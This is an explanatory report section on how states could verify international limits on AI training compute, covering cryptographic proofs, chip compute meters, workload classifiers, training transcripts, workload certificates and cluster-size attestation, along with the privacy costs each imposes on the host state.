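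### Proving a statement about hidden numbers

A zero-knowledge proof lets the host convince the verifier that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. A false statement has only a negligible chance of passing.

For a threshold report, the host could commit to its weekly totals using sealed commitments that anyone can add together without opening them. The verifier would combine these into one commitment to the quarterly total. In units of 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, the limit is 100,000 and the total is 62,208, which leaves a gap of 37,792. The host would then prove that the sealed gap can be written with 17 binary digits, without revealing the digits. If the total had exceeded the limit, the gap would be negative and could not be written this way. An ordinary computer needs well under a second for a proof this small.

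Proving that a training run took place as claimed takes far more computation. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites published proving times for earlier systems, including Kaizen, which takes 882 seconds to prove a single training step of an image-recognition network with ten million weights. At that pace, 100,000 steps would take 2.8 years, and a language model with 70 billion weights is about 7,000 times larger. Proofs are faster for light fine-tuning, which adjusts a small set of added weights in an existing model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports about 17 seconds per step to produce a proof and under 8 milliseconds to check it.

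Liang and colleagues' own method takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with over a billion weights, based on adding up timings for the main components. It proves how well a finished model performs on data that an auditor chooses after the developer has committed to the weights. Because it doesn't cover training, it cannot establish how much compute the developer used. The auditor also has to know the model's architecture, which many developers would rather keep secret.

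A secure enclave is an alternative that needs less computation. It could add up the counts, compare the sum with the limit and sign only the answer. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the slowdown from Nvidia's version at under 7% when running a language model with 8 billion weights, and close to zero for one with 70 billion. But the verifier then has to trust the hardware manufacturer, while the proof of the 17 digits relies on mathematics. However, that proof covers only the numbers in the envelopes and cannot show that they came from the chips.

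### Adding up figures from several sites

Secure aggregation lets the verifier learn a total without learning the figures that were added. Suppose the 20,000 chips are at three sites, A, B and C, whose totals for the quarter are 20, 25 and 17, in units of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Each pair of sites agrees on a secret random number, which one site adds to its figure and the other subtracts. Suppose A and B choose 412, A and C choose 87, and B and C choose 655, and everyone keeps only the last three digits of any result, as a car's odometer would.

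- A sends 20 + 412 + 87 = 519.
- B sends 25 − 412 + 655 = 268.
- C sends 17 − 87 − 655 = −725, which becomes 275.

The verifier adds these up and gets 1,062, or 62 after dropping the leading digit. The random numbers have all cancelled out, and each message alone looks like a random number. The arithmetic takes very little computation. In practice, though, the random numbers no longer cancel if one site fails to report, and a site could mask a false figure as easily as a true one. An enclave at each site would therefore have to compute and sign the masked figure.

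A sum still reveals some information about the figures that went into it. In *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output*, Baccarini, Blanton and Zou (2022) calculated how much an average reveals in salary surveys modelled on a study of the gender pay gap in Boston. With at least five other honest participants, seeing the average removed less than 5% of an attacker's uncertainty about a person's salary. Reducing that to 1% required 24 other honest participants. Data centres are harder to protect, because one giant site among small ones would account for most of the sum.

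A sum of only two participants' figures protects neither, since each can subtract its own figure to find the other's. The United States and China would therefore hide nothing from each other by publishing only a joint total. Repeated sums are also risky if the group barely changes. When one new data centre joins nine old ones whose work is steady, the rise in the total is a good estimate of the new centre's figure. Baccarini and colleagues found that two overlapping surveys gave the best protection when half the participants changed between them.

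### Signing as one of many

With a group signature, the verifier can tell that some member of a group signed but not which one. Researchers at IBM, Intel and Hewlett-Packard developed a hardware version, Direct Anonymous Attestation, in 2004 for the security chips in ordinary computers. When a chip joins the group, an issuer, usually its manufacturer, certifies a secret key that stays inside the chip. To sign a report, the chip gives a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a certified key. Even the issuer cannot tell which chip signed.

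If chips were fully anonymous, one chip could sign 20,000 reports and pass for a whole data centre. To prevent this, both sides agree on a label for each period, such as "first quarter", and every chip derives a pseudonym from the label and its secret key. A chip that signs twice in one quarter uses the same pseudonym both times, so the verifier notices. In the next quarter, all the pseudonyms are new and the verifier can't match them to the old ones.

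The verifier can still count pseudonyms and so learn the number of chips, which is more than a simple threshold report should reveal. It may also learn something from the group, for instance if the group contains only one recent chip model, or from the network address that a signature comes from. If someone extracts a key, the verifier will find it harder to work out which chip has been compromised. Each signature takes a chip little computing, but Nvidia would have to issue new keys and change its firmware. A data centre could achieve much the same effect more easily by having one device check all the chips' signatures on site and sign a single report, though both sides would have to trust that device.

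### Whether one honest total is already military intelligence

None of these tools hides the answer, and a general in the host state might object that even one true total is military intelligence. The total reveals the minimum number of chips the country has and the maximum size of model it could have trained. A series of totals shows how fast capacity is growing. A signed total is also more useful to a rival than an estimate, because the rival no longer has to allow for error.

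A national total would be especially revealing when combined with other evidence. Suppose a country reported 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for a quarter, but the data centres its rival had found by satellite could have performed at most 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The rival would then know that at least 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> came from sites it had not found, and would start looking for them. Military planners would be right to worry about this, since Harack and colleagues expect armed forces to keep the locations of their chips secret if they consider the chips crucial to their power.

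The usual reply is that rivals know much of this already. Harack and colleagues argue that a verification method does not reduce security if the other side's own monitoring would have uncovered everything the method might accidentally reveal. If each modern AI chip accounts for 1.4 kilowatts, including servers and cooling, 20,000 of them draw about 28 megawatts, which is hard to hide. Ansari notes that infrared imaging can detect heat from undeclared data centres, and that analysts can roughly estimate FLOP from energy use.

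Such estimates show capacity much better than use. Scientific simulations can draw power in ways similar to AI training, and Ansari found no published study of how often analysts relying on power data would mistake other work for training. Harack and colleagues think satellites and spies can show the broad shape of a country's investments in chips and electricity, but cannot reliably show what the chips compute. Power meters inside the buildings would be more precise, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest using them to check declared totals. But the meters' raw readings, much like the weekly totals above, could reveal when a training run began and ended. Baker and colleagues therefore propose analysing the data confidentially, on small clusters that both sides can physically secure.

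The reply is convincing for large civilian data centres that the host has declared. For these, a threshold report adds less than one bit of information to what a competent intelligence service already knows, and a quarterly total mainly adds the chips' average use. Official reports also help the verifier, which can cite them in public without exposing its own spies. The reply fails for secret military sites, because their owner has taken steps to hide them from satellites and power data. A host state could protect those sites by reporting only on declared ones, but the verifier would then have to accept knowing nothing about the rest.

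## Proving how much training compute was used

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a hidden number is below a limit, but the number has to come from the chips and measure what the agreement limits. People who discuss limits on training compute often conflate the claim that a set of chips performed a certain amount of arithmetic in a certain period with the claim that a certain amount of arithmetic went into one model. Meters on the chips could establish the first claim without anyone knowing what the chips were computing, but establishing the second requires some knowledge of the work. Existing rules concern the second claim, since the European threshold and the former American one both apply to a single model.

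### What a meter on the chip would count

O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a chip could measure its own compute by counting clock cycles or some other sign of activity. It could also count the operations in its matrix-multiplication units, or the data moving between the chip and its memory. Nobody seems to have published measurements of how far off each count would be on a real accelerator, but the way the chips work shows whether each would overestimate or underestimate compute.

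Clock cycles are the easiest to count. A chip can perform only a fixed number of operations per cycle, so multiplying the cycles by that maximum gives an upper bound. The bound is often loose, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Baker and colleagues estimate that AI chips achieve from below 1% to around 90% of their peak speed. In the earlier example of 20,000 chips running for a quarter, a cycle count would give 1.56 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, although the chips had performed only 6.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The host could not use that count to prove that it had stayed below a limit of 10<sup>26</sup>. The bound is wrong if the designer has understated how many operations the chip can perform per cycle. Inspectors could check the designer's figure by removing the layers of sample chips and scanning the circuits.

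A counter on the matrix units would come closer, since matrix multiplication makes up nearly all the arithmetic in a large model. It would miss computation elsewhere on the chip and would include repeated work. Each training step has a forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, note that the backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Developers often repeat parts of the forward pass during the backward pass, because recomputing a result can be quicker than fetching it from memory. If they repeat the whole forward pass, the chip performs four units of arithmetic instead of three, and the counter overstates the useful work by a third. Baker and colleagues call the larger figure hardware FLOP and the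 smaller one model FLOP. An agreement would have to specify which one it limits. It would also need a rule about precision, since many chips perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

Memory traffic is the worst guide of the three. To produce one token (a word or part of a word) for one user, a model with 70 billion weights has to read about 140 gigabytes of weights at 16-bit precision and perform about 140 billion operations, or roughly one per byte. In training, the chips process thousands of tokens each time they read the weights, so they can do thousands of times as much arithmetic for the same traffic. A meter that infers computation from memory traffic would therefore greatly overstate a chatbot's work if it were calibrated on training, and would miss most of a training run if it were calibrated on a chatbot.

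In a threshold report, an overcount can only hurt the host, which might fail the check despite keeping the agreement, while an undercount could let a violation through. A verifier could therefore accept even a crude cycle counter as long as it never undercounts, though the host would want a more precise one.

### Adding up signed counts

Suppose each chip counts its operations on a counter that can only increase, kept in storage that only approved firmware can write to. One chip in the example signs a reading of 4.00 × 10<sup>21</sup> on 1 January and another of 7.11 × 10<sup>21</sup> on 31 March, so it performed 3.11 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations in between. If the operator moved the chip from site A to site B during the quarter, A's report might cover the range from 4.00 × 10<sup>21</sup> to 5.20 × 10<sup>21</sup>, and B's might cover 5.20 × 10<sup>21</sup> to 7.11 × 10<sup>21</sup>.

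Every operation has one place on one chip's counter, so overlapping ranges would reveal a double count, and a gap would reveal a missing report. An idle chip would still have to report two identical readings, because otherwise an operator could pass off a busy chip as switched off. Double counting can also happen when a cloud company and its customer both report the same job, and the simplest remedy is to accept figures only from chips. A device on site could check the signatures and ranges and release only the threshold report. These checks cover only chips that the verifier knows about.

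### Why a total doesn't give the figure for one model

In the example, 5.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> of the quarter's 6.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations went into one large model. The signed counts would look the same if the total had come from ten models of about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations each, a quarter of weather simulations, or 20,000 chips answering users' questions.

One model's training can also be divided among several reported totals. A run that used 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in each of three quarters would reach 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, though every quarterly total might stay below 10<sup>26</sup>. The run could also be divided among several sites or companies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* advises verifiers to assume that a cloud company's apparently separate customers may all be working for one actor, which could split a job in sequence or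 in parallel.

To count all the compute used to train a model, the verifier has to track its weights across runs. If one run starts from the final weights of another, both trained the same model and their compute should be added together. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) considers a developer who reports one long run as many short ones, each supposedly "initialized" where the last one stopped. He would require every run to start from weights produced by a known random-number generator from a short seed, so that the verifier can reproduce those weights and check whether the run really started from scratch.

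The agreement would still have to define which training compute counts toward a model. If a developer trains a small model on text generated by a much larger one, the small model may depend heavily on the larger one's training, but tracing the small model's weights back through training would never reveal the connection.

### Telling training from other work

Several research groups have tested whether an outsider can recognise training from a chip's physical behaviour, without looking at code or data. Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. Their 1,404 runs covered nine types of GPU and included training of models with 7 to 70 billion weights, on machines with up to eight GPUs. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and did not measurably slow the chips.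 Its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest cases, which included disguised training.

The classifier also wrongly flagged about 3% of non-training runs as training. At that rate, a data centre using 20,000 chips only for inference (running finished models for users) would have around 600 chips wrongly flagged. Rahman and Tajdari also have to assume that the operator can't falsify the readings. Those readings pass through software the operator controls, so a governance feature would have to protect them in hardware.

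Using the verifier's own instrument avoids this assumption. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy in tests with seventeen models of 4 to 21 billion weights. They also disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. A classifier trained without examples of the disguise being tested still detected three of the four at least 99% of the time. It detected the fourth only 48% to 88% of the time, until the researchers added a rule that raised detection to at least 98%.

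*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that learns what the declared work looks like and flags everything else, so it needs no examples of cheating. On one H200 with a small model of 168 million weights, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but the same frequency across 20,000 chips would produce more than 2,000 false alarms an hour. If the operator trains a model while the verifier is recording the permitted work as a baseline, the monitor can later miss hidden training and give no sign that anything is wrong.

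A single meter for the whole building would be much easier to install. In large training runs, thousands of chips compute and then exchange results together about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this rhythm in simulated data. With a false alarm rate of 1%, they detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings. The best disguise they found hid up to 73% of five-minute periods, but at least 87% of the disguised runs were detected within a day. In small-scale experiments, this disguise also forced the developer to use 93% to 267% more compute for the same result, and the extra arithmetic helps the verifier by raising the total on the meters. The method still needs to be tested in a real data centre, and other work with a similar rhythm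 would also trigger it.

China would have its own reason to worry about sensors. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which attackers used physical signals from chips to recover a model's architecture, its weights or the text users had typed. A foreign government with a fast probe on every GPU would hold recordings it could analyse for other purposes. A slower probe might be enough for verification, since the classifier lost little accuracy when the researchers kept only one in every 256 samples. The building-wide method needs two readings a second.

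Even a perfect classifier would only show how much of the total compute was used for training. It couldn't distinguish training one large model from training ten small ones.

### Training transcripts

Shavit's proposal links the chips' work to particular models by recording the weights in a chip's memory. Because the weights at any moment result from all the training up to then, a record of them can serve as a fingerprint of the run.

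1. At random moments, the firmware pauses the chip and copies the weights in its memory to the developer's own storage. In Shavit's calculations each chip does this about once every ten days. A single chip holds only a fraction of a large model's weights.
2. The firmware hashes the copy and keeps the hash where the developer can't change it.
3. For each run, the developer keeps a transcript, which contains the settings and random seed, the training data in the order of use, and checkpoints (complete copies of the weights at regular intervals). The verifier receives only hashes of the transcript.
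4. Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes. For each one, the developer has to name the transcript it belongs to.
5. The developer then brings the actual transcript to a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster confirms that the transcript matches the hashes.
6. The cluster picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, *W*<sub>*i*</sub> and *W*<sub>*i*+*k*</sub>, and repeats the *k* training steps between them. If the repetition ends at *W*′<sub>*i*+*k*</sub>, the segment passes when the distance ‖*W*<sub>*i*+*k*</sub> − *W*′<sub>*i*+*k*</sub>‖ is below a small tolerance ε.
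7. The cluster works out from the transcript whether the run broke the rule, and reports the result.

For a rule on compute, the last step is a simple calculation from the number of weights and training tokens. Training an ordinary language model takes about six operations per weight for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. A model with 300 billion weights trained on 30 trillion tokens would need about 5.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is the size of the run in the example.

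Inspectors need to check only a small share of a developer's chips to catch a large run. A run of 1.27 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, spread over a year, occupies about 4,000 chips as fast as the H100. If the developer owns 100,000, a randomly chosen chip has a 4% chance of having taken part and a 95% chance of having stored at least one hash in the past thirty days, so a single inspection has about a 3.8% chance of finding evidence. Sixty inspections a year would give the verifier about a 90% chance of catching the run (1 − 0.962<sup>60</sup>). For the same chance of catching a run of 2.56 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, it would need about 3,000. Only hashes from after the run has passed the limit prove a violation, so Shavit promises detection only for runs of at least twice the limit. A verifier could compensate by searching for runs half as large.

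The re-running in step 6 is the weak part. Two honest runs of the same steps can give slightly different weights, because computers round their results and different chips add numbers in different orders. *Hawkeye* (2026) lists rounding and the order of addition inside Nvidia's matrix units among the causes, and concludes that even a correct computation may not match bit for bit. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports a method that eliminated the differences between three older types of Nvidia GPU. The tests covered an image-recognition network and the fine-tuning of GPT-2, both tiny by current standards. Without such a method, the verifier has to accept small differences, and a cheat can try to construct a false transcript that stays within the accepted range.

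Shavit acknowledges that nobody has a provably secure way to detect false transcripts. Two years later, Baker and colleagues list many more tests. For example, the order of the training data should be verifiably random, and each checkpoint should show signs of having memorised the most recent training data. But they report that researchers have tried these defences in only a few experiments. A random data order is impossible in some forms of reinforcement learning, where the model generates its training data during training.

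Another drawback is that the developer needs a transcript to account for every run that used a sampled chip, because an inspector can't tell from a hash whether it comes from a forbidden run or a student's experiment. Chips that do scientific computing may have no weights to record, and Shavit would exempt some of them until there is a reliable way to recognise training.

### Workload certificates

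Baker and colleagues outline an alternative in which most of the checking happens on the chips while a job runs or soon afterwards. This approach relies on secure boot to keep approved system software on every AI chip and ordinary processor in the cluster.

1. When the operator loads a job, it declares whether the job is training or inference and where in memory the weights and data will be.
2. The system software compares this declaration with the code and with what happens in memory. During training, for instance, the weights should keep changing.
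3. It tests whatever the agreement asks about, such as whether the job stayed below a compute limit.
4. The chip signs a certificate with the result and the amount of computation the job took.
5. The chip keeps a secure count of its certificates, so the operator can't quietly delete one.

A certificate can also attest that a model came from particular code and data. If each certificate recorded hashes of the weights at the start and end of a job, the verifier could follow a model from one job to the next and add up the compute, even when the jobs ran months apart.

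The second step is the hardest. An operator could disguise weights as other data, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such tricks among the unsolved problems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the feasibility of recognising training from values in memory as medium, and expects development to take up to three years. A cluster might also contain a processor that lacks the approved software and could issue unrecorded instructions, so the chips would have to check one another's attestations. An open-source version with limited functions exists, but nobody has published measurements of how much the complete system would slow computation.

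The certificates are also only as reliable as the chips' security. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's enclave and root-of-trust technologies. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

### Who would see weights, data and code

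| Method | Where weights, data or code lie open | What the verifier receives |
|---|---|---|
| Compute meters | Nowhere outside the developer's normal work | A total or a threshold report |
| Workload classification | Nowhere, but sensor recordings can leak some of them | Recordings, or only a verdict |
| Training transcripts | In the chip's firmware, then in the trusted cluster | Hashes, serial numbers and a verdict |
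| Workload certificates | In the system software, and in an enclave or trusted cluster if the parties use one | Signed certificates with a verdict |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | On the developer's own machines | The claim and its proof |

None of these methods requires an official of the verifying state to read weights, training data or source code. But in the transcript and certificate schemes, software that the verifier relies on reads all three, and China's fear of hidden functions applies to such software. For example, Shavit's firmware has to locate the weights in memory, and one way to do this is to match the code on the chip with the developer's source code. He recognises that developers may refuse to show the verifier their source code, in which case this comparison would also have to take place in the trusted cluster.

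An enclave would keep the developer's secrets from the verifier's staff as long as it is secure and its program releases only the agreed answer. Baker and colleagues mention that a verifier might run tests in an enclave without fully disclosing them, so that the developer couldn't prepare for them. A host state should be very wary of this, because it would be letting an unknown foreign program read its most valuable models. It could limit each answer to a single bit, but the verifier could choose what that bit meant, and many answers together could reveal much more. Letting the host read every test in advance would be safer, but it would also help a cheating developer prepare. On Nvidia chips, the host would also have to trust an American company's enclave. A Chinese developer already trusts Nvidia with its weights whenever it trains on these chips, but that doesn't involve running a foreign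 government's program alongside them.

A trusted cluster inside the host state would remove more of the exposure. The transcripts would never cross the border, and the host could guard against leaks through doors, cables and radio signals while the verifier supplied and protected the computers. Machines that had held a model's weights would have to stay in the building or be destroyed there. The developer would still be exposed through the verdict and through whatever the chips do before the transcript reaches the building. For example, the facility couldn't protect the developer from firmware that secretly copies weights on the 20,000 chips outside it.

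### What cryptographic proofs of training cost

Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid this problem because the developer could produce them with its own software and machines, and the verifier would not need to trust either. The obstacle is the amount of computation they require. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) compares published results. VeriLoRA takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove one step of light fine-tuning for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* presents a faster method, but no model size is stated for it.

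At a thousandfold overhead, the nine-week run in the example would take more than 170 years to prove on the same hardware. That estimate is optimistic because ordinary training, unlike light fine-tuning, changes all the weights. Memory is also a problem. One fine-tuning step for a model with 7 billion weights allocates about 2.9 terabytes in total and fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the software proves the model layer by layer.

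The method of Liang and colleagues takes 131 seconds for the main components of a model with 13 billion weights, but it doesn't cover training. They cite discouraging figures for proofs of training, including about 100 hours for a certificate of private training on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of very small images.

A developer could commit to all the steps and prove only a random sample. At 249 seconds each, a hundred proofs would take about seven hours. If a tenth of the steps were false, the sample would almost certainly include one of them. But a developer could present parts of two different runs as one by falsifying only the step where they join, which the sample would probably miss. Baker and colleagues discuss the same weakness in transcripts, and recommend tests that take little compute on every segment and thorough tests on a few.

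### Whether a total alone can support a limit on single runs

Training a model can't have taken more compute than the combined total of all the chips that could have contributed to it. If that total is below the limit, so is every training run on those chips, and nobody has to inspect the work. But the total has to include all compute since the earliest date on which the run could have begun. The 20,000 chips in the example perform 6.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations a quarter, so at the same pace they would pass the limit of 10<sup>26</sup> after about 145 days. From then on, their total could no longer rule out a forbidden model, even if they hadn't trained one.

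A whole country's total would pass such a limit much sooner. A country that reported 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a quarter could have trained, from start to finish in that time, at most three models that each took 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The verifier would know the maximum number of violations but not whether any had happened. Classifying workloads would lower the maximum by excluding inference and scientific work, but a large AI power's total would probably still be far above the limit.

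Baker and colleagues would use the total differently, to check that the developer has declared all its work. The verifier first confirms the declared runs, through transcripts or certificates, and then calculates how many chip-hours they should have taken:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × share of peak achieved)

The run of 5.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations accounts for 30 million of the quarter's 43.2 million chip-hours, assuming each chip averaged half its peak of 3.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per hour. The operator also has to explain the other 13 million. If the chips actually averaged 55% of peak, the run would have needed only about 27 million chip-hours, leaving enough to train an undeclared model with about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A gap of that size is tolerable if the limit is 10<sup>26</sup> operations but far too large if it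 is 10<sup>24</sup>. An accurate counter of matrix operations would reduce this uncertainty, though the verifier would still have to allow for repeated work.

An aggregate total can therefore show that no individual run exceeded a limit only when the limit is higher than everything the chips could have contributed to one model. Otherwise the host has to let trusted software examine the work. If China refused that, negotiators could limit the total instead, for example by capping the operations that all declared chips perform in a quarter. The cap would need only meters and a threshold report. But it would restrict chatbots and weather forecasts along with the training of dangerous models, and a state could still put nearly all of the permitted operations into one model.

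## Proving the size of a cluster

A chip can perform only so many operations a second, so the number of chips in a cluster limits how much training the cluster can do. A report on cluster size would therefore not require a compute meter or access to weights, data or code. But the two sides would first have to agree on which chips belong to the same cluster.

### Which chips belong together

Chips that train one model together constantly exchange results over two kinds of network. *Agora* (2026) gives speeds of hundreds of gigabytes a second for the links inside a node (a group of closely connected chips) and tens of gigabytes a second for the network between nodes. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a data centre where 72 Nvidia GPUs form a pod that fills two racks, and a slower network connects the pods across the hall. *UB-Mesh* (2025) describes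 a similar hierarchy for neural processing units like Huawei's, in which about 1,000 chips form a pod, up to 8,000 form a "SuperPod", and a data-centre network can connect 100,000 or more.

The size of a cluster therefore depends on the slowest link an agreement counts. Suppose the 20,000 chips in the earlier example stand in pods of 72. The building contains 278 small clusters if the agreement counts only links faster than 100 gigabytes a second, but one large cluster if it counts anything above 12.5 gigabytes a second. The revoked American order used the lower figure. According to Ansari, its reporting duty covered clusters with networking above 100 gigabits (12.5 gigabytes) a second and more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. Reaching that speed would take 100,000 chips of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second.

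Defining a cluster by its building can't replace a rule about links, because a cluster can extend beyond one building. The data centre with the 72-GPU pods, for example, draws 150 megawatts and is one part of a planned one-gigawatt cluster.

A rule about single links can also mislead. If one cable of 50 gigabytes a second connected two halls of 10,000 chips, the cable would count as fast, but each chip's share of it would be only 5 megabytes a second. Engineers avoid this problem by measuring bisection bandwidth. They divide the chips into two equal halves at the network's weakest point and add up the capacity of all the links between the halves:

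*B* = min Σ *b*<sub>ℓ</sub>

Here *b*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the capacity of each link that crosses the divide, and the minimum is over all ways of halving the cluster. *A Unified Metric Architecture for AI Infrastructure* (2025) calls this bandwidth the main factor in how well training scales across many chips. An agreement could treat two groups of chips as one cluster if the bandwidth between them, divided by the number of chips, exceeded a set figure.

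### Counting chips by their keys

An attestation of cluster size could use the keys that already identify individual chips. It might work like this:

1. The verifier sends a nonce to a checking device inside the data centre, which passes it on to the chips.
2. Each chip sends a challenge to other chips that it can reach at the agreed speed, and checks their answers against the manufacturer's certificates.
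3. The chip signs a list of the keys that answered, together with the nonce.
4. The checking device confirms that the chips at both ends of each link have signed for it. It then combines the lists into a map and counts the distinct keys in each connected group.
5. The device signs and releases only the total, or a threshold report such as "no cluster here has more than 12,000 chips".

A network of 20,000 chips contains about 200 million pairs, but the chips wouldn't have to test every pair. If each chip tested a few others at random, the overlapping lists would almost certainly show that all the chips belonged to one network. Current chips would need new firmware to do this, and O'Gara and colleagues describe designing a complete system to verify the number of connected chips as an open research question.

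The keys should stay on site, because Nvidia could compare a list of them with its sales records and identify chips smuggled into China. Anonymous signatures would reduce this risk while still letting the verifier count chips.

A more serious problem is that the signatures prove only that *at least* this many chips are connected, while a limit on cluster size requires proof that there are no more. An operator could hide 5,000 chips by keeping them out of the test, and other equipment might not reveal them. O'Gara and colleagues explain that a server's main processor may have no information about the wider network, and that network cards and switches detect only the devices directly attached to them. Management software has more complete information, but the operator runs it and could tamper with it.

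Encryption could turn the count into an upper limit. If chips encrypted everything they sent and gave the decryption keys only to chips on the signed list, an unlisted chip could not take part in training. The H100 has hardware to encrypt traffic between itself and the main processor, but O'Gara and colleagues expect that its fast links to other GPUs would need similar hardware. Newer Blackwell systems already encrypt those links. The verifier would also have to trust that the firmware rejects unlisted chips.

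The operator could get around this by sending data through the main processor instead of the direct links, though this would be slower. A few compromised chips could also act as a bridge between two clusters that appear separate, and pass on the averaged results of training. This would take fewer compromised chips than cheating compute meters, because the operator would have to corrupt the meter on every chip it wanted to hide. Ansari notes that the H100 already counts the traffic on both its direct links and its connection to the main processor, which might expose such detours. But the manufacturer designed these counters for debugging, and software can reach them through the firmware. Separate monitors on the network would not depend on the chips' own counters.

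### How chip count limits training compute

If *N* chips each have a peak speed of *P* operations per second and run for *T* seconds, then

training compute ≤ *N* × *P* × *T*

For chips of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and a period of 90 days, this gives

*N* = 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (10<sup>15</sup> × 7,776,000) ≈ 12,860

A cluster of that size could not exceed the limit in 90 days even if every chip ran at full speed the whole time. The verifier would not need to know what the chips were doing or whether they were on.

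The result depends heavily on the period, because a training run can continue from one quarter into the next. The table shows the largest cluster that cannot exceed each limit over longer training runs.

| Length of training | Limit of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 1,286 chips | 12,860 chips |
| One year | 317 chips | 3,170 chips |
| Two years | 158 chips | 1,585 chips |

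Peak speed matters just as much. If the chips perform 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones and the agreement counts both equally, all the figures in the table halve. A site with several types of chip would have to report their combined peak speed, since the number of chips would be a poor measure of its computing power.

The ceiling also limits an honest host to less computing than the agreement allows, because no cluster runs at its peak all the time. The 20,000 chips in the example would pass a compute check for the quarter but fail a size check, because their ceiling is 1.56 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If the operator cut the cluster to 12,860 chips and still averaged 40% of peak, it could perform only about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or 40% of what the agreement allowed.

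In return, the host keeps nearly everything about its activity private. A size report is the same whether the chips train one large model, answer users' questions or stand idle, so it doesn't reveal the workload, the weights, or when a training run starts or fails. It does reveal the site's capacity, and a rival could use an exact count to estimate the largest model the site could train. Regular reports would also show how quickly new chips arrived. Because American policy targets China's supply of advanced chips, that growth rate may be more sensitive for China than the amount of computing a site does in a quarter. A threshold report would hide the growth rate unless the site crossed the limit.

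### Chips that work together only in a fixed set

The count is more reliable if the hardware prevents chips from joining a larger cluster. RAND's 2024 report *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* introduced the idea of a fixed set, in which chips communicate at full speed only with a group chosen in advance. The idea began as a condition of sale, because RAND was looking for technical features that would justify exempting chips from American export controls.

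In O'Gara and colleagues' version, each chip accepts fast connections only from the chips in its own pod. The chips check for unauthorised changes, such as altered firmware or an additional chip, and stop working if they find any. Harack and colleagues describe a simpler version that does not modify the chips. A few dozen GPUs connect to the outside world through a single low-bandwidth network interface. This version needs constant monitoring because anyone with access could rearrange the cables.

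The limit works because training and inference need very different amounts of communication. Developers commonly split the training data among pods that each hold a copy of the model. After every step, the pods exchange gradients, which are the corrections to the weights that each pod has calculated from its share of the data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* works through an example based on Meta's Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion weights, and pods of 128 H100s:

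- At 16 bits per weight, the gradients take up about 810 gigabytes. A pod sends and receives that amount every 6.2 seconds, or about 131 gigabytes a second in each direction.
- A pod that only processes text for users needs about 85 kilobytes a second for the incoming tokens.

Training needs about 1.5 million times the data rate of a chatbot, which leaves a lot of room for a limit that stops the first and permits the second. The same calculation also accounts for training methods that send a hundred times less data a hundred times less often, which reduces the requirement to 13.1 megabytes a second. The suggested limit for each pod is one megabit (125 kilobytes) a second, which would make even that kind of training about a hundred times slower.

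Splitting the model itself would not easily get around the limit. A developer could put different layers of one very large model on 128 pods and pass intermediate results from pod to pod. At 125 kilobytes a second, the system would process about 12.5 tokens a second, or 1,250 if compression made it a hundred times faster, compared with 2.6 million tokens a second in Llama's training.

A limit of one megabit a second would be very inconvenient for the operator. Loading the Llama model into a pod would take about 75 days, so the operator would need short periods of fast access, perhaps once every 48 hours. Pods that generate images or video might also exceed the limit. A fixed set of 128 chips prohibits large clusters as well as verifying cluster size, so China could accept it only for data centres that it was willing not to use for large-scale training.

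### Whether a factory limit is control from abroad

If nobody can change a chip's limit after manufacture, a foreign government cannot use it to switch the chip off or threaten to tighten it during a crisis. The chips also need no signal or permission to keep running. China might still object that a foreign company had decided what Chinese data centres could do, but it would know the full extent of the restriction before buying the chips. That objection would mostly disappear if Huawei built the limit into its own chips under an agreement that also bound American chips.

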